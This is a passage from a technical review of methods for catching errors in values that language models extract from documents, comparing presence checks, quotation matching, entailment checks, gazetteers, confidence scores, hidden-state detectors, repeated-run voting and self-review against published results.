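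Compared with plain text, LMDX raised F1 on a set of registration forms from 59.8 to 71.7 for PaLM 2-S and from 69.4 to 75.2 for Gemini Pro, with no training on examples from that set. Both models are now long outdated. The discard rule may explain only a small part of the gain, because Perot and colleagues also trained the models on other forms, told them where each line was on the page, and took a majority vote over 16 answers. In a separate test on advertising forms, F1 fell by 15 points when they replaced the positions with line numbers, and by 1.5 when they used one answer instead of 16. They didn't test the system without the discard rule.

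The paper says that this rule discards all hallucinations, which is true only if "hallucination" means text that isn't on the stated line. If the model puts an invoice's subtotal in the field for the total, the value passes because the subtotal is on the stated line. The rule also misses errors made in reading the page, because the program compares the value with the software's reading. If that software reads a 3 as an 8, the wrong digit will match.

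In *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts*, Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest measurement of a presence check. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to list every place in posts about disasters and to count how often each appeared. A program then removed places that weren't in the post and reduced any count that was too high.

| Measure | Before the check | After the check |
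|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

These figures are for a basic prompt without examples. With seven other prompts, precision rose by 12 to 14 points and recall fell by no more than one point.

A precision of 0.66 means about 52 wrong entries for every 100 correct ones, and a precision of 0.78 means about 28. Since the check lost almost no correct entries, it removed an estimated 45% or so of the wrong ones. The paper doesn't separate invented places from inflated counts, so the catch rate for invented places alone is unknown.

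In the same study, a presence check helped little when the model had to choose among real places. One post about a fire in the Greek town of Mati also mentions Athens and Greece in its hashtags. Only Mati burned, but all three names are in the post, so all three would pass the check. When Hameed and colleagues asked for only the affected places, Llama 3.3 had a precision of 0.62 even after the check. In their full collection, 1,831 of the 2,649 places mentioned were affected, so a program that returned every place would have had a precision of about 0.69. This comparison may slightly understate the model's precision, since an answer such as "Jatlaan" for "Jatlaan Canal" could count as an error.

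### A real quotation may not support the value

Asking the model for a quotation can help a reader see why it chose a value, but a program that searches the source for the quotation tests only whether the model copied it correctly. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) defines a "grounding rate" as the share of quoted passages that occur word for word in the source, and notes that this rate measures whether a reader can trace a quotation to the text, not whether the quotation supports the value.

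The UN disaster study lets us compare this rate with accuracy. Andreozzi and colleagues asked each model for up to three pieces of evidence per event, then searched the document for each piece. The table shows five of the ten models and the older spaCy program. F1 covers hazards, places and years together.

| System | Evidence found word for word | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 86.0 |
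| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.6% | 79.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.3% | 68.2 |
| spaCy program | 100% | 44.2 |

The most accurate model had one of the lowest rates of exact quotation. The least accurate system, the spaCy program, had a perfect rate because it copies whole sentences from the document, even when it misinterprets them. Across the ten language models, the correlation between exact quotation and accuracy is about −0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. There is no sign that models with more exact quotations extract more accurately.

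The instructions allowed "short excerpts or paraphrases", and a faithful paraphrase fails the search, so GPT-5.4's 47.2% doesn't mean that it invented half its evidence. A developer who uses quotation matching as a check has to forbid paraphrase, or the false alarm rate will be very high.

Models can quote accurately when the instructions require it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 medical questions, giving them sections of four clinical guidelines. Every claim in an answer had to come with an exact quotation. A program checked the quotations, allowing differences in capitals and formatting, and an ellipsis in the middle. Another model, whose judgements the researchers had compared with human ones, then decided whether the quotations fully supported the claim.

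| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted almost perfectly, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Most of the other claims were partly supported, for instance because a sentence contained several details and the quotation covered only some of them. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported many of the claims for which the model had quoted too little.

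The gap should be smaller in extraction, where a value usually contains one claim. Wang checked 100 of the extracted species traits and judged that the quotation supported the value in all 100. With a sample of that size, the true share is probably at least 96%. The task was easy because the quotations averaged 17 characters and each description covered a single species, so the model had little chance of attaching a trait to the wrong one. Wang, the paper's only author, was also the only rater. Another language model generated the species descriptions, so a value can match its quotation and still be false.

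Disaster reports are harder because they mix several events, dates and places. In the flood record, "Tuesday" is quoted correctly from the report, but it is the wrong day.

### Does the passage imply the value?

A stricter test is whether the passage *entails* the value, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the value. Researchers usually classify a passage as entailing a statement, contradicting it, or leaving it open, which they call *neutral*. Unlike the checks above, this test needs a model to make the judgement.

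Recent systems combine the extracted fields into a full statement before checking them. *ODKE+* (2025), a system for collecting facts from web text, writes a sentence for each extracted fact and keeps the fact only if a language model says the passage supports it. *TriQua* (2026) keeps the fact in structured form, including qualifiers such as a time or place, and has the model compare each part with the evidence. If the passage doesn't entail the fact, the model must also mark the part responsible.

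Applied to the flood record, the test gives these results:

| Statement | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| The flood in Santa Rosa happened in California. | neutral |
| The flood in Santa Rosa happened on 12 May 2026. | contradiction |
| The flood in Santa Rosa killed two people. | neutral |
| The flood in Santa Rosa happened on 9–10 May 2026. | entailment |

Unlike the search for the value, the test accepts the correct date and rejects the death toll. The statement has to name the event and the role of the value. A looser statement, such as "The report mentions Tuesday 12 May", would pass because officials met that day. The checker needs both the text of the report and its date.

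The checker can also be wrong. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compared automatic judgements with human ones on 80 claims. A model trained specifically to recognise entailment disagreed with the human labels in 32 cases in one set-up and 12 in another. GPT-4o, a general language model given a prompt, disagreed in five. Even that error rate, about 6%, is similar to the share of wrong values in a good extraction, so the checker would flag some correct values.

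*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison of these checks. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract 39,964 facts, each with a supporting passage, from 2,000 climate papers. A typical fact is that one climate model contains a particular atmosphere model. The researchers recorded the result of every check on every fact, so we can calculate how each check would have performed alone. Before any check, 5.9% of the facts were wrong.

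| Check used alone | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type rules | 30% | 27% | 5.7% |
| Fuzzy match of the quotation | 9% | 4% | 5.6% |
| Does the passage support the fact? | 84% | 15% | 1.1% |

The type rules were barely better than chance at separating wrong facts from right ones. They checked whether a relation connected the kinds of things the schema allows, such as a climate model and its component. This stops some reversed facts, but most of the facts they removed were true statements that didn't fit the schema. For example, one paper reported that a climate model produces a wind variable, but the schema allowed only a component of a model to produce one.

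The quotation check failed for a different reason. For about nine in ten of the wrong facts, the extraction model had copied a real passage from the paper and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so the program found the passage and did not flag the fact. About 86% of the facts that the check did flag were correct, perhaps because converting the PDFs to text had changed some of the wording. Acharya and colleagues still value the check because it lets a reader trace each fact to its source, which is a good reason to keep it even though it missed most of the errors.

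The support check did far better, but the table probably overstates how well. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged both whether facts were supported and whether they were correct, so a mistake it made both times would count as a success. Human labels give some reassurance, since Gemini's support judgements agreed with the majority of three annotators on 97.7% of a sample of 1,000 facts. The annotators accepted 625 (99.0%) of the 631 facts in that sample that passed all three checks.

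The support check is also cheap, at about $3 for 27,900 facts, compared with about $400 for the extraction. The bigger drawback is that it rejected 15% of the correct facts, or about 5,500 in all. It rejected some of these because the supporting evidence was spread over several parts of a paper, or because a reader needed specialist knowledge to see the connection.

### LLM-GeoDis: three databases and one parse

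For places, a program can also compare several reference databases with each other. Ronco and colleagues did this for EM-DAT, a widely used international disaster database whose location field is free text. An entry might list some towns, a province in brackets and a misspelt district. Their dataset, LLM-GeoDis, covers disasters from 2000 to 2024.

GPT-4o first parses each entry, which means that it splits the text into separate places and arranges them by level (province, district and town). It receives the country from EM-DAT and has instructions to correct small errors but not to add places. Three lookups then run separately:

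- GADM, a database of administrative boundaries, uses the fuzzy matching described above.
- OpenStreetMap receives a query that combines the place with its province or country.
- Wikidata, a free database of facts, returns candidates with the same name. The program prefers those in the right country and close to the right province.

A reliability score from 0 to 4 combines the results. It rises when more databases return a match, when the GADM and OpenStreetMap areas overlap, and when the Wikidata point lies inside both areas.

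The system placed 14,215 disasters on the map, or 92% of the records with any location text, whereas EM-DAT's staff had geocoded only about 54% by hand. The databases agreed well with each other. GADM and OpenStreetMap areas overlapped by 86.5% on average, and 89.2% of the Wikidata points fell inside the GADM area.

Agreement among the databases is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three lookups start from the same parse. Suppose an entry says only "Santa Rosa" and gives the country as the United States, and GPT-4o places it in California. The GADM lookup will then search within California, the OpenStreetMap query will be "Santa Rosa, California", and the Wikidata lookup will favour the Santa Rosa nearest to California. All three will agree and the score will be high, even if the disaster was in Santa Rosa, New Mexico. The databases can therefore expose a bad match or a disputed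 boundary but not a parsing error. Supplying the country does prevent most confusion between places in different countries.

A comparison with the manual geocodes can expose such errors, because EM-DAT's staff didn't use GPT-4o's parse. The researchers made this comparison for their own results and for GDIS, an earlier dataset that combined automatic matching with a lot of manual work. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. A score of 1 means the shapes are identical.

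| Comparison with manual geocodes | LLM-GeoDis (GADM areas) | GDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Single places entirely outside the manual area | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Whole disasters entirely outside the manual area | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Median Jaccard index for whole disasters | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Completely misplaced locations are therefore rare in LLM-GeoDis, but the shapes often differ. If one dataset records a district of 250 km² and the other records the whole 1,000 km² province that contains it, the Jaccard index is only 0.25. Such differences are probably common, since the sources use different boundaries and levels of detail. This is consistent with the audit of the UN disaster records, where the wrong extent was much more common than the wrong place.

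The low percentages in the first two rows may also understate the error rate. If the manual record covers a whole province, the wrong town in that province still falls inside it. Ronco and colleagues add that the manual geocodes may contain errors. They don't report whether locations with a high reliability score match the manual ones more often, so the error rates at scores of 1 and 4 can't be compared.

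### Are gazetteers still needed?

Language models know a great deal about places, so they might make a gazetteer unnecessary. Horde-Vo and colleagues tested part of this idea with five text encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They encoded a description of each of about 51,000 places, then encoded a place name with its surrounding text and looked for the closest description.

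They compared two ways of searching. The first searched every place at once. The second followed the gazetteer's hierarchy from continents to countries, provinces and cities, and at each level kept only the best candidates and the places inside them. The table shows results for two of the encoders, using descriptions generated from the gazetteer.

| Encoder and texts | Right country, all places at once | Right country, with hierarchy | Within 161 km, all places at once | Within 161 km, with hierarchy |
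|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, news about epidemics | 26% | 84% | 12% | 47% |
| EmbeddingGemma, news about epidemics | 70% | 90% | 53% | 56% |
| EmbeddingGemma, local newspapers | 52% | 56% | 47% | 36% |

The hierarchy helped most with countries, raising BGE's accuracy from 26% to 84% by preventing similar-sounding matches on the wrong continent. It was much less reliable for finding the right town, and it made EmbeddingGemma worse on local newspapers, which contain many ambiguous names. The researchers suggest that encoders represent provinces and districts poorly. If the search picks the wrong province, it can no longer reach the right town. The scoring also accounts for part of the shortfall because it measured distance from the centre of an area, and the centre of a large, correctly chosen district can be more than 161 km from the place in the text.

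Horde-Vo and colleagues conclude that gazetteers are still necessary. That is reasonable for encoders, but they didn't test generative models such as GPT-5, which can compare candidates and reason about the text. The agent that looked up place names from humanitarian reports in GeoNames is better evidence for those models, because it combined a language model with a gazetteer.

Gazetteers also often omit historical names, local nicknames and spellings in other languages, so a failed lookup is weak evidence of an error. Deleting every place from the UN disaster records that the geocoder couldn't find would also have removed faithful descriptions such as "Brisbane River catchment area".

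## Do the model's confidence and repeated runs single out the wrong values?

The checks in the previous section compare a value with something outside the model. A program can also look for signs of uncertainty from the model itself. The simplest sign is a confidence score that the model states with each value. The program can also read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. With an open model, a separate classifier can read the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model's layers compute for each token. The program can also run the model several times and count how often the answers agree.

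All of these signals usually do better than chance at identifying wrong values. They work worst on errors that a model makes confidently and repeats on every run, and many plausible but wrong values are of this kind.

### Calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the share of values that are right. If a model gives 100 values a confidence of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident.

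A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 values right and gives all 100 a confidence of 0.9. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't distinguish the ten wrong values from the rest. Researchers therefore also measure the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every right value scores above every wrong one.

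The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. In general, a model that gets a share p of values right and always states p has a Brier score of p(1 − p). A model whose stated confidence scores worse than that would have done better to give the same number every time.

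### Stated confidence on 43 psychology papers

In *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026) had five models extract 18 fields from each of 43 papers in network psychometrics, which studies how symptoms and moods influence one another. The fields ranged from the sample size to the software packages used. The models gave each value a confidence between 0 and 1, and could write "check" instead of guessing. The researchers graded the values against an existing human-coded dataset.

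The table leaves out the "check" answers. Its fourth column shows the Brier score each model would have had if its confidence had always equaled its success rate.

| Model | Values right | Mean confidence | Brier score if constant | Actual Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 92.6% | 0.921 | 0.069 | 0.064 | 0.767 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.2% | 0.920 | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.673 |
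| GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 0.911 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.630 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 89.8% | 0.964 | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.620 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89.5% | 0.956 | 0.094 | 0.112 | 0.561 |

GPT-5.2 was underconfident when it reported low or middling confidence and overconfident when it reported the highest confidence. These errors cancelled out, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated on average. Only Opus's confidence scores did better than giving every value the same score. GPT-5 mini's confidence was barely better than chance at telling right values from wrong ones.

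The field a value belongs to predicts whether it is wrong about as well as the models' stated confidence does. The models got the sample size wrong 1.9% of the time and the estimation software 27.4% of the time. Ranking all the values only by their field's error rate gives an AUC of about 0.74, higher than the stated confidence of every model except Opus. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it uses the same papers to rank the fields and to test the ranking. Even so, measuring error rates by field on a sample gives a signal comparable to most of these scores.

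The "check" option didn't help much either. GPT-5 mini used it for 11.0% of values, and the other models used it for at most 2.5%. Yet 9.3% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong, compared with 7.3 to 10.1% for the others.

Simsa and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can help people decide what to review first, but that nobody should rely on it alone. They suggest having a person review values with confidence below a threshold such as 0.85, but don't report how many errors that would catch.

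### A better score for addresses

Confidence scores can work much better when they draw on more than the model's own stated confidence. In *A System for Name and Address Parsing with Large Language Models* (Tarannum, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 splits names and addresses into 17 fields. A program then calculates a confidence score from whether the record passes rules (for example, that the ZIP code belongs to the state), how closely a second parse agrees with the first, and how rare the words are.

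| Confidence | Share of records | Records right |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 78% | 99.9% |
| 70–89% | 18% | 97.8% |
| Below 70% | 4% | 89.2% |

These scores are too low, although Tarannum and colleagues describe them as well calibrated. Records with a confidence below 70% were right 89% of the time. The scores still rank the records well. By the figures in the table, reviewing only the lowest band would catch about 48% of the wrong records, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Reviewing the lowest two bands would catch about 91%, with a false alarm rate of 21%.

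The bands average 99.1% accuracy, but the paper gives 99.8% overall, so the error rate could be 0.9% or 0.2%. The task also suits this approach unusually well, because almost every value is in the input and postal rules expose many mistakes. A flood report, for example, has nothing like a ZIP code to check "California" against.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities require no extra computation, because the model already produces them when it generates a value. The usual score, the average log probability of the value's tokens, has two weaknesses for extraction. A model may divide its probability between "USA" and "United States", which makes a correct value look doubtful. Schema enforcement can also raise a wrong value's probability by ruling out a better answer, as it did with the invented death toll of 2. Software that records the probability after masking would give such a forced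 value a fairly high confidence score.

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, tested average token probabilities on four extraction datasets and found that their ability to detect errors varied widely from model to model. They couldn't test GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro this way, because neither model's interface revealed the probabilities. (Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, the company behind a rival scoring method in the same paper.)

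*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) directly compares three signals on fields that GPT-4o extracted from business invoices. The test set had 267 values, about 27% of them wrong.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five runs | 0.744 |

At a threshold of 0.5, stated confidence and token probability flagged no values. Five-run agreement flagged values on which fewer than half the runs agreed. The published scores imply that it caught about 13% of the wrong values, with a false alarm rate below 1%. A stricter threshold would have caught more wrong values but also raised more false alarms.

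Averaging token probabilities also loses information. One very uncertain digit in a long invoice number hardly changes the average, but it can make the whole value wrong. When Kumar trained a classifier on 1,072 labelled values, using details such as the lowest token probability as well as the average, the AUC rose to 0.880. The classifier also used the field type and a second reading of the document, so the improvement can't be attributed to the token details alone. Adding signals from the page, such as how clearly the text-recognition software could read the words, raised the AUC to 0.928.

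Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy for this full system on the 80% of values it was most confident about. That is impossible if 27% of all the values are wrong. Setting aside 20 of every 100 values removes at most 20 of the 27 wrong ones, so at least seven of the remaining 80, or about 9%, must be wrong. The 99.1% may belong to a smaller group of very confident values.

### Reading the hidden states: ReDD and SCAPE

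The strongest results for a signal from inside the model come from Chao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Deep Dive*, published in the proceedings of the VLDB database conference. Their system, ReDD, turns a collection of documents into tables that can answer a database query. Its error detector, SCAPE, works as follows:

1. An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, extracts the values. The software keeps the hidden states for the tokens of each value and condenses them into one list of numbers per layer.
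2. For each layer, a small classifier learns from 50 labelled values to estimate the probability that a value is wrong.
3. SCAPE treats the layers' estimates together as a point in a space with one dimension per layer. With another 150 labelled values, it divides this space into regions and ranks them by how well they separate true labels ("right" or "wrong") from false ones.
4. It keeps the best regions until they cover a chosen share, 1 − α, of the true labels.
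5. For a new value, it tests both labels against these regions. It accepts the value if "right" is the only label that fits, and flags it if "wrong" fits as well or instead.

A variant called SCAPE-Hyb adds a dimension for how strongly the layers' classifiers disagree with one another.

The method is a form of conformal prediction, which attaches a statistical guarantee to a model's predictions. The guarantee here is that the labels that fit will include the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α. The main experiments used an α of 0.15, so that probability was at least 85%.

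The guarantee assumes that the labelled values and the new ones are *exchangeable*, roughly as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Values labelled on news reports would not support a guarantee for institutional reports, where dates and places appear differently. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may weaken when the documents change.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee does not set a minimum share of wrong values that the detector must catch, because it covers right and wrong values together. If 7% of values are wrong, a detector that labels every value "right" is correct 93% of the time, so it satisfies an 85% guarantee without catching any wrong values. A guarantee for wrong values would have to be calibrated on wrong values alone, and at that error rate 150 labelled values include only about ten wrong ones.

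The measured results therefore matter more than the theorem. In the experiments, flagged values went to a correction step, such as human review. The table shows the share of table cells that were wrong or missing after this step.

| Dataset | No check | Self-consistency | Stated confidence | SCAPE-Hyb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 6.2% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Bird | 8.3% | 7.3% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
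| Galois | 7.4% | 6.6% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| FDA filings | 9.2% | 8.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| CUAD (legal contracts) | 18.7% | 17.9% | 13.7% | 2.1% |

Self-consistency removed 4 to 15% of the errors, stated confidence 21 to 29%, and SCAPE-Hyb 82 to 89%. If the corrections were right, these shares are close to catch rates. All three had false alarm rates of about 4 to 8%. Flagging 5% of cells at random would catch 5% of the errors, so self-consistency did only slightly better than chance on most datasets. On the contracts, it removed 4% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 7.5%, which is no better than chance.

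The paper's headline result is that ReDD cuts the share of wrong rows from as much as 30% to below 1%. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where between 1.0 and 2.1% of cells were still wrong or missing, because one wrong cell makes a whole row wrong. Even so, the improvement is large.

Reducing errors requires people to review more values. On Spider, SCAPE-Hyb reached 97.5% accuracy when people reviewed 9.2% of the values and 99.8% when they reviewed 31%.

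Two things limit how widely these results apply. GPT-5 wrote the Spider and Bird documents from finished tables, which probably makes them easier than ordinary text, though the FDA filings and contracts are real. The method also needs about 200 labelled values for each query and access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used with the leading commercial models when their interface returns only text.

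### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Self-consistency works with any model. The software sends the same text and prompt several times, puts the answers in a common format, and either keeps the most common answer or flags values that too few runs agree on. The runs need some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so the runs mostly repeat each other.

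Suppose that each run is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, and that wrong runs all give the same wrong value. With five runs, the majority is wrong if at least three are, which has the probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

For q = 20%, this is 5.8%. The gain depends entirely on independence, as the other rows of this table show.

| How the errors arise | One run wrong | Majority of five wrong |
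|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 20% chance of error in each run | 20% | 5.8% |
| The same 20% of items are wrong in every run | 20% | 20% |
| 10% of items are always wrong, and the rest err 11% of the time | 19.9% | 11.0% |

Measuring only the error rate of a single run would not distinguish these cases. In the last one, voting almost eliminates the random errors, but it cannot correct the 10% of items that are wrong in every run, however many runs there are.

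Using agreement as a flag has the same limit. In the last case, software that flags every item on which the five runs are not unanimous flags about 40 of every 100. Of the 60 that pass, ten (17%) are wrong. All of the repeated errors pass, and most of the flagged items are ones the model usually gets right.

In the flood record, the date might well vary between runs, because "Tuesday" and "last weekend" could both fill the field. But if California comes from a strong association in the training data, it will probably appear in all five runs.

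Some systems turn agreement between runs into labels that sound like measures of accuracy. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) labels a number "high" confidence if every run returns it, the source clearly matches the requested group of patients, and no inference was necessary, and "medium" if at least half the runs agree. These rules are sensible, but like the uncalibrated confidence labels in the UN disaster records, they don't show how often a "high" value is wrong.

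### One monument, a hundred times

Repetition can remove some errors but not others, and one experiment separates the two. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | 214 m too far north, 39 m too far east | 316 m too far north, 2–3 m too far east |
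| Scatter, north to south (standard deviation) | 153 m | 18.5 m |
| Scatter, east to west (standard deviation) | 32 m | 15 m |
| Typical error of one answer (root mean square) | 268 m | 317 m |

The figures fit together through the rule

typical error² = offset² + scatter².

For GPT-4o, the straight-line offset is 218 m and the scatter is 156 m, which combine to 268 m. Averaging many answers shrinks the scatter towards zero but does not change the offset, so the average of GPT-4o's 100 answers was still 218 m from the column. Averaging changed almost nothing for Gemini.

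Gemini's answers agreed far more closely with each other but were farther from the truth. Using close agreement as a sign of accuracy would have meant choosing the worse model. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that better-known landmarks to the north, such as the Golden Roof, shift the estimates towards them. That is consistent with models' bias towards famous places, though one monument isn't enough to establish it.

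They also gave the models 840 points across Austria, asked which federal state each was in, and took the most common of five answers. GPT-4o was still wrong for 19% of the points and Gemini for 14%. Both models are now old, and both tests measured memory rather than extraction. An offset of 300 m also would not matter on most flood maps, but the same arithmetic applies when a model picks the wrong town every time.

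### Do runs agree more when the value is right?

On real extraction tasks, agreement between repeated runs is a fairly good indicator of which fields are difficult. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to extract information from public health studies about COVID-19. They ran the extraction ten times for 116 fields from 16 papers and found that the most common answer for each field appeared in 71% of runs on average. In a separate assessment of 24 papers, reviewers judged whether each extracted value was acceptable.

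| Field | Average agreement | Acceptable values |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 0.94 | 90% |
| Objective | 0.86 | 92% |
| Setting | 0.86 | 92% |
| Time period | 0.69 | 54% |
| Participants or population | 0.61 | 67% |
| Outcome | 0.55 | 50% |
| Health measure studied | 0.52 | 46% |

Fields with more agreement were generally more accurate. But the researchers don't report whether, within a field, the values that stayed the same were right more often, which would have to be true for agreement to help check individual values. Consistent answers can still be wrong. For each of two trials, the model described the control group in exactly the same words all ten times, but reviewers found only one of the two descriptions acceptable. For the time period, it sometimes gave the date on which a journal had received or accepted the paper, a misreading it could easily repeat across runs. Low agreement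 can also be harmless, since a change from "were" to "are" counted as a different answer.

In *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity and relation extraction*, Yao, Nédellec and colleagues (2026) tested the link between consistency and accuracy more directly. They had four models extract relations from documents about plant diseases, with five runs per document. About two-thirds of the relations recorded where a pest, plant or carrier had been found. For each document, the researchers compared how consistent the relations were across runs with how accurate they were. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.30, so consistency explained at most 9% of the variation in accuracy between documents. Qwen3 was about half as consistent as GPT-4o-mini but almost equally accurate.

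The study probably understates the link between stability and accuracy somewhat, because its stability measure counted two names for the same insect as a disagreement, while its accuracy measure accepted both. It also compared whole documents rather than single values, so it doesn't show what share of wrong values repeated runs would catch.

Newer models often give the same answer on repeated runs, which leaves few disagreements for voting to resolve. *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* used models to label files in biomedical repositories and found that repeated runs of GPT-5.2 gave different labels for only 4.6% of files. The runs agreed almost as often on files that human annotators found uncertain (94.4%) as on files they were sure about (95.3%). By contrast, *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* found that the outcome data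 extracted by three older models matched across sessions only 45 to 66% of the time.

Voting may not help even when repeated runs disagree. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* had GPT-5-mini judge the quality of studies five times. All five ratings matched in only 62% of cases, but taking the most common rating had little effect on performance. A model may give the wrong rating in most runs but not all, in which case voting keeps the error. These ratings were judgements rather than extracted facts.

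### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors as a separate category, using questions about science and general knowledge. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. In larger models of the same family, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for extraction, repeated runs will catch a smaller share of the errors that better models make.

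The researchers then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers, using four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | AUC, errors that vary | AUC, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among runs | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability the model gives to "this answer is true" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
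| Classifier on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The collapse in the first row follows largely from the definition, since errors that never vary can't show up as variation. The other rows are more informative. Token probabilities also fell close to chance, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times usually assigns it a high probability. The hidden states kept much of their value, which fits SCAPE's good results, but they lost some of it on new kinds of question. When Tan and colleagues trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its AUC for repeated errors was between 0.69 and 0.79. (They also found that different models seldom repeat the same error, which is a reason to try a second model.)

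In the available studies of extraction itself, repeated runs caught only about 13% of the wrong values on Kumar's invoices and 4 to 15% in the experiments by Chao and colleagues. Both groups were promoting another method and used a fixed threshold for agreement, so a carefully tuned version would probably catch more. Neither study supports treating a value as verified because every run returned it.

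Low agreement or low confidence is still a reasonable way to choose which values a person checks first. Before skipping the rest, that person should check a random sample of the values on which every run agreed, because more runs of the same model are unlikely to expose the errors left among them.

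## Does it help to have the model review its own answer?

In self-review, a model judges a value it has already returned, rather than extracting it again and possibly repeating the same mistake. This takes one or more extra calls but no second model or database. On extraction tasks, prompts that ask for a review have mostly produced small gains, and a review can also replace a right value with a wrong one.

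### Four ways to review one field

In the invented flood report, the model filled the region field with "California", although the report includes no region. Four forms of self-review would each treat that value differently.

| Form | What the model does | What could happen to "California" |
|---|---|---|
| General review | Rereads its record, with an instruction to find problems and improve it | It may fix the date and leave the region alone, or "improve" the region to "Sonoma County, California" |
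| Yes/no question | Answers "Does the report establish that Santa Rosa is in California?" | "No" removes the value |
| Chain-of-verification | Writes checking questions, answers them without seeing the record, then revises it | "Which region does the report name?" gives "none", so the model changes the field to null |
| Trained self-verification | Runs a similar check before every answer, because its training taught it to | If a second answer disagrees with "California", the model returns null |

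*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which the model drafts an answer, plans questions that would expose mistakes in the draft, answers them independently, and then writes a revised version. In the "factored" variant, the model can't see the draft while it answers the questions. The paper reports that models are usually more accurate when answering these individual questions than when stating the same facts in a long text.

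The wording of the question matters as much as the method. A model asked "Is Santa Rosa in California?" is likely to say yes, because California has a Santa Rosa. It is more useful to ask whether the report establishes that the Santa Rosa it mentions is the one in California.

### Why hide the first answer?

If "California" is already in the prompt, the model becomes more likely to write it again, whether or not the report supports it.

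Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how seeing its first answer affects whether a model changes it. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then answered again. The second prompt either showed the model's first choice or replaced it with "xx", and some versions added advice from a fictitious second model. Across all versions, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first choice was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed its answer.

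A changed answer isn't necessarily better. The researchers ran the model at temperature 1, so some of the changes were random. They also found that the model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. A prompt that tells a model to find problems might similarly lead it to change correct answers, although the experiment didn't test such a prompt.

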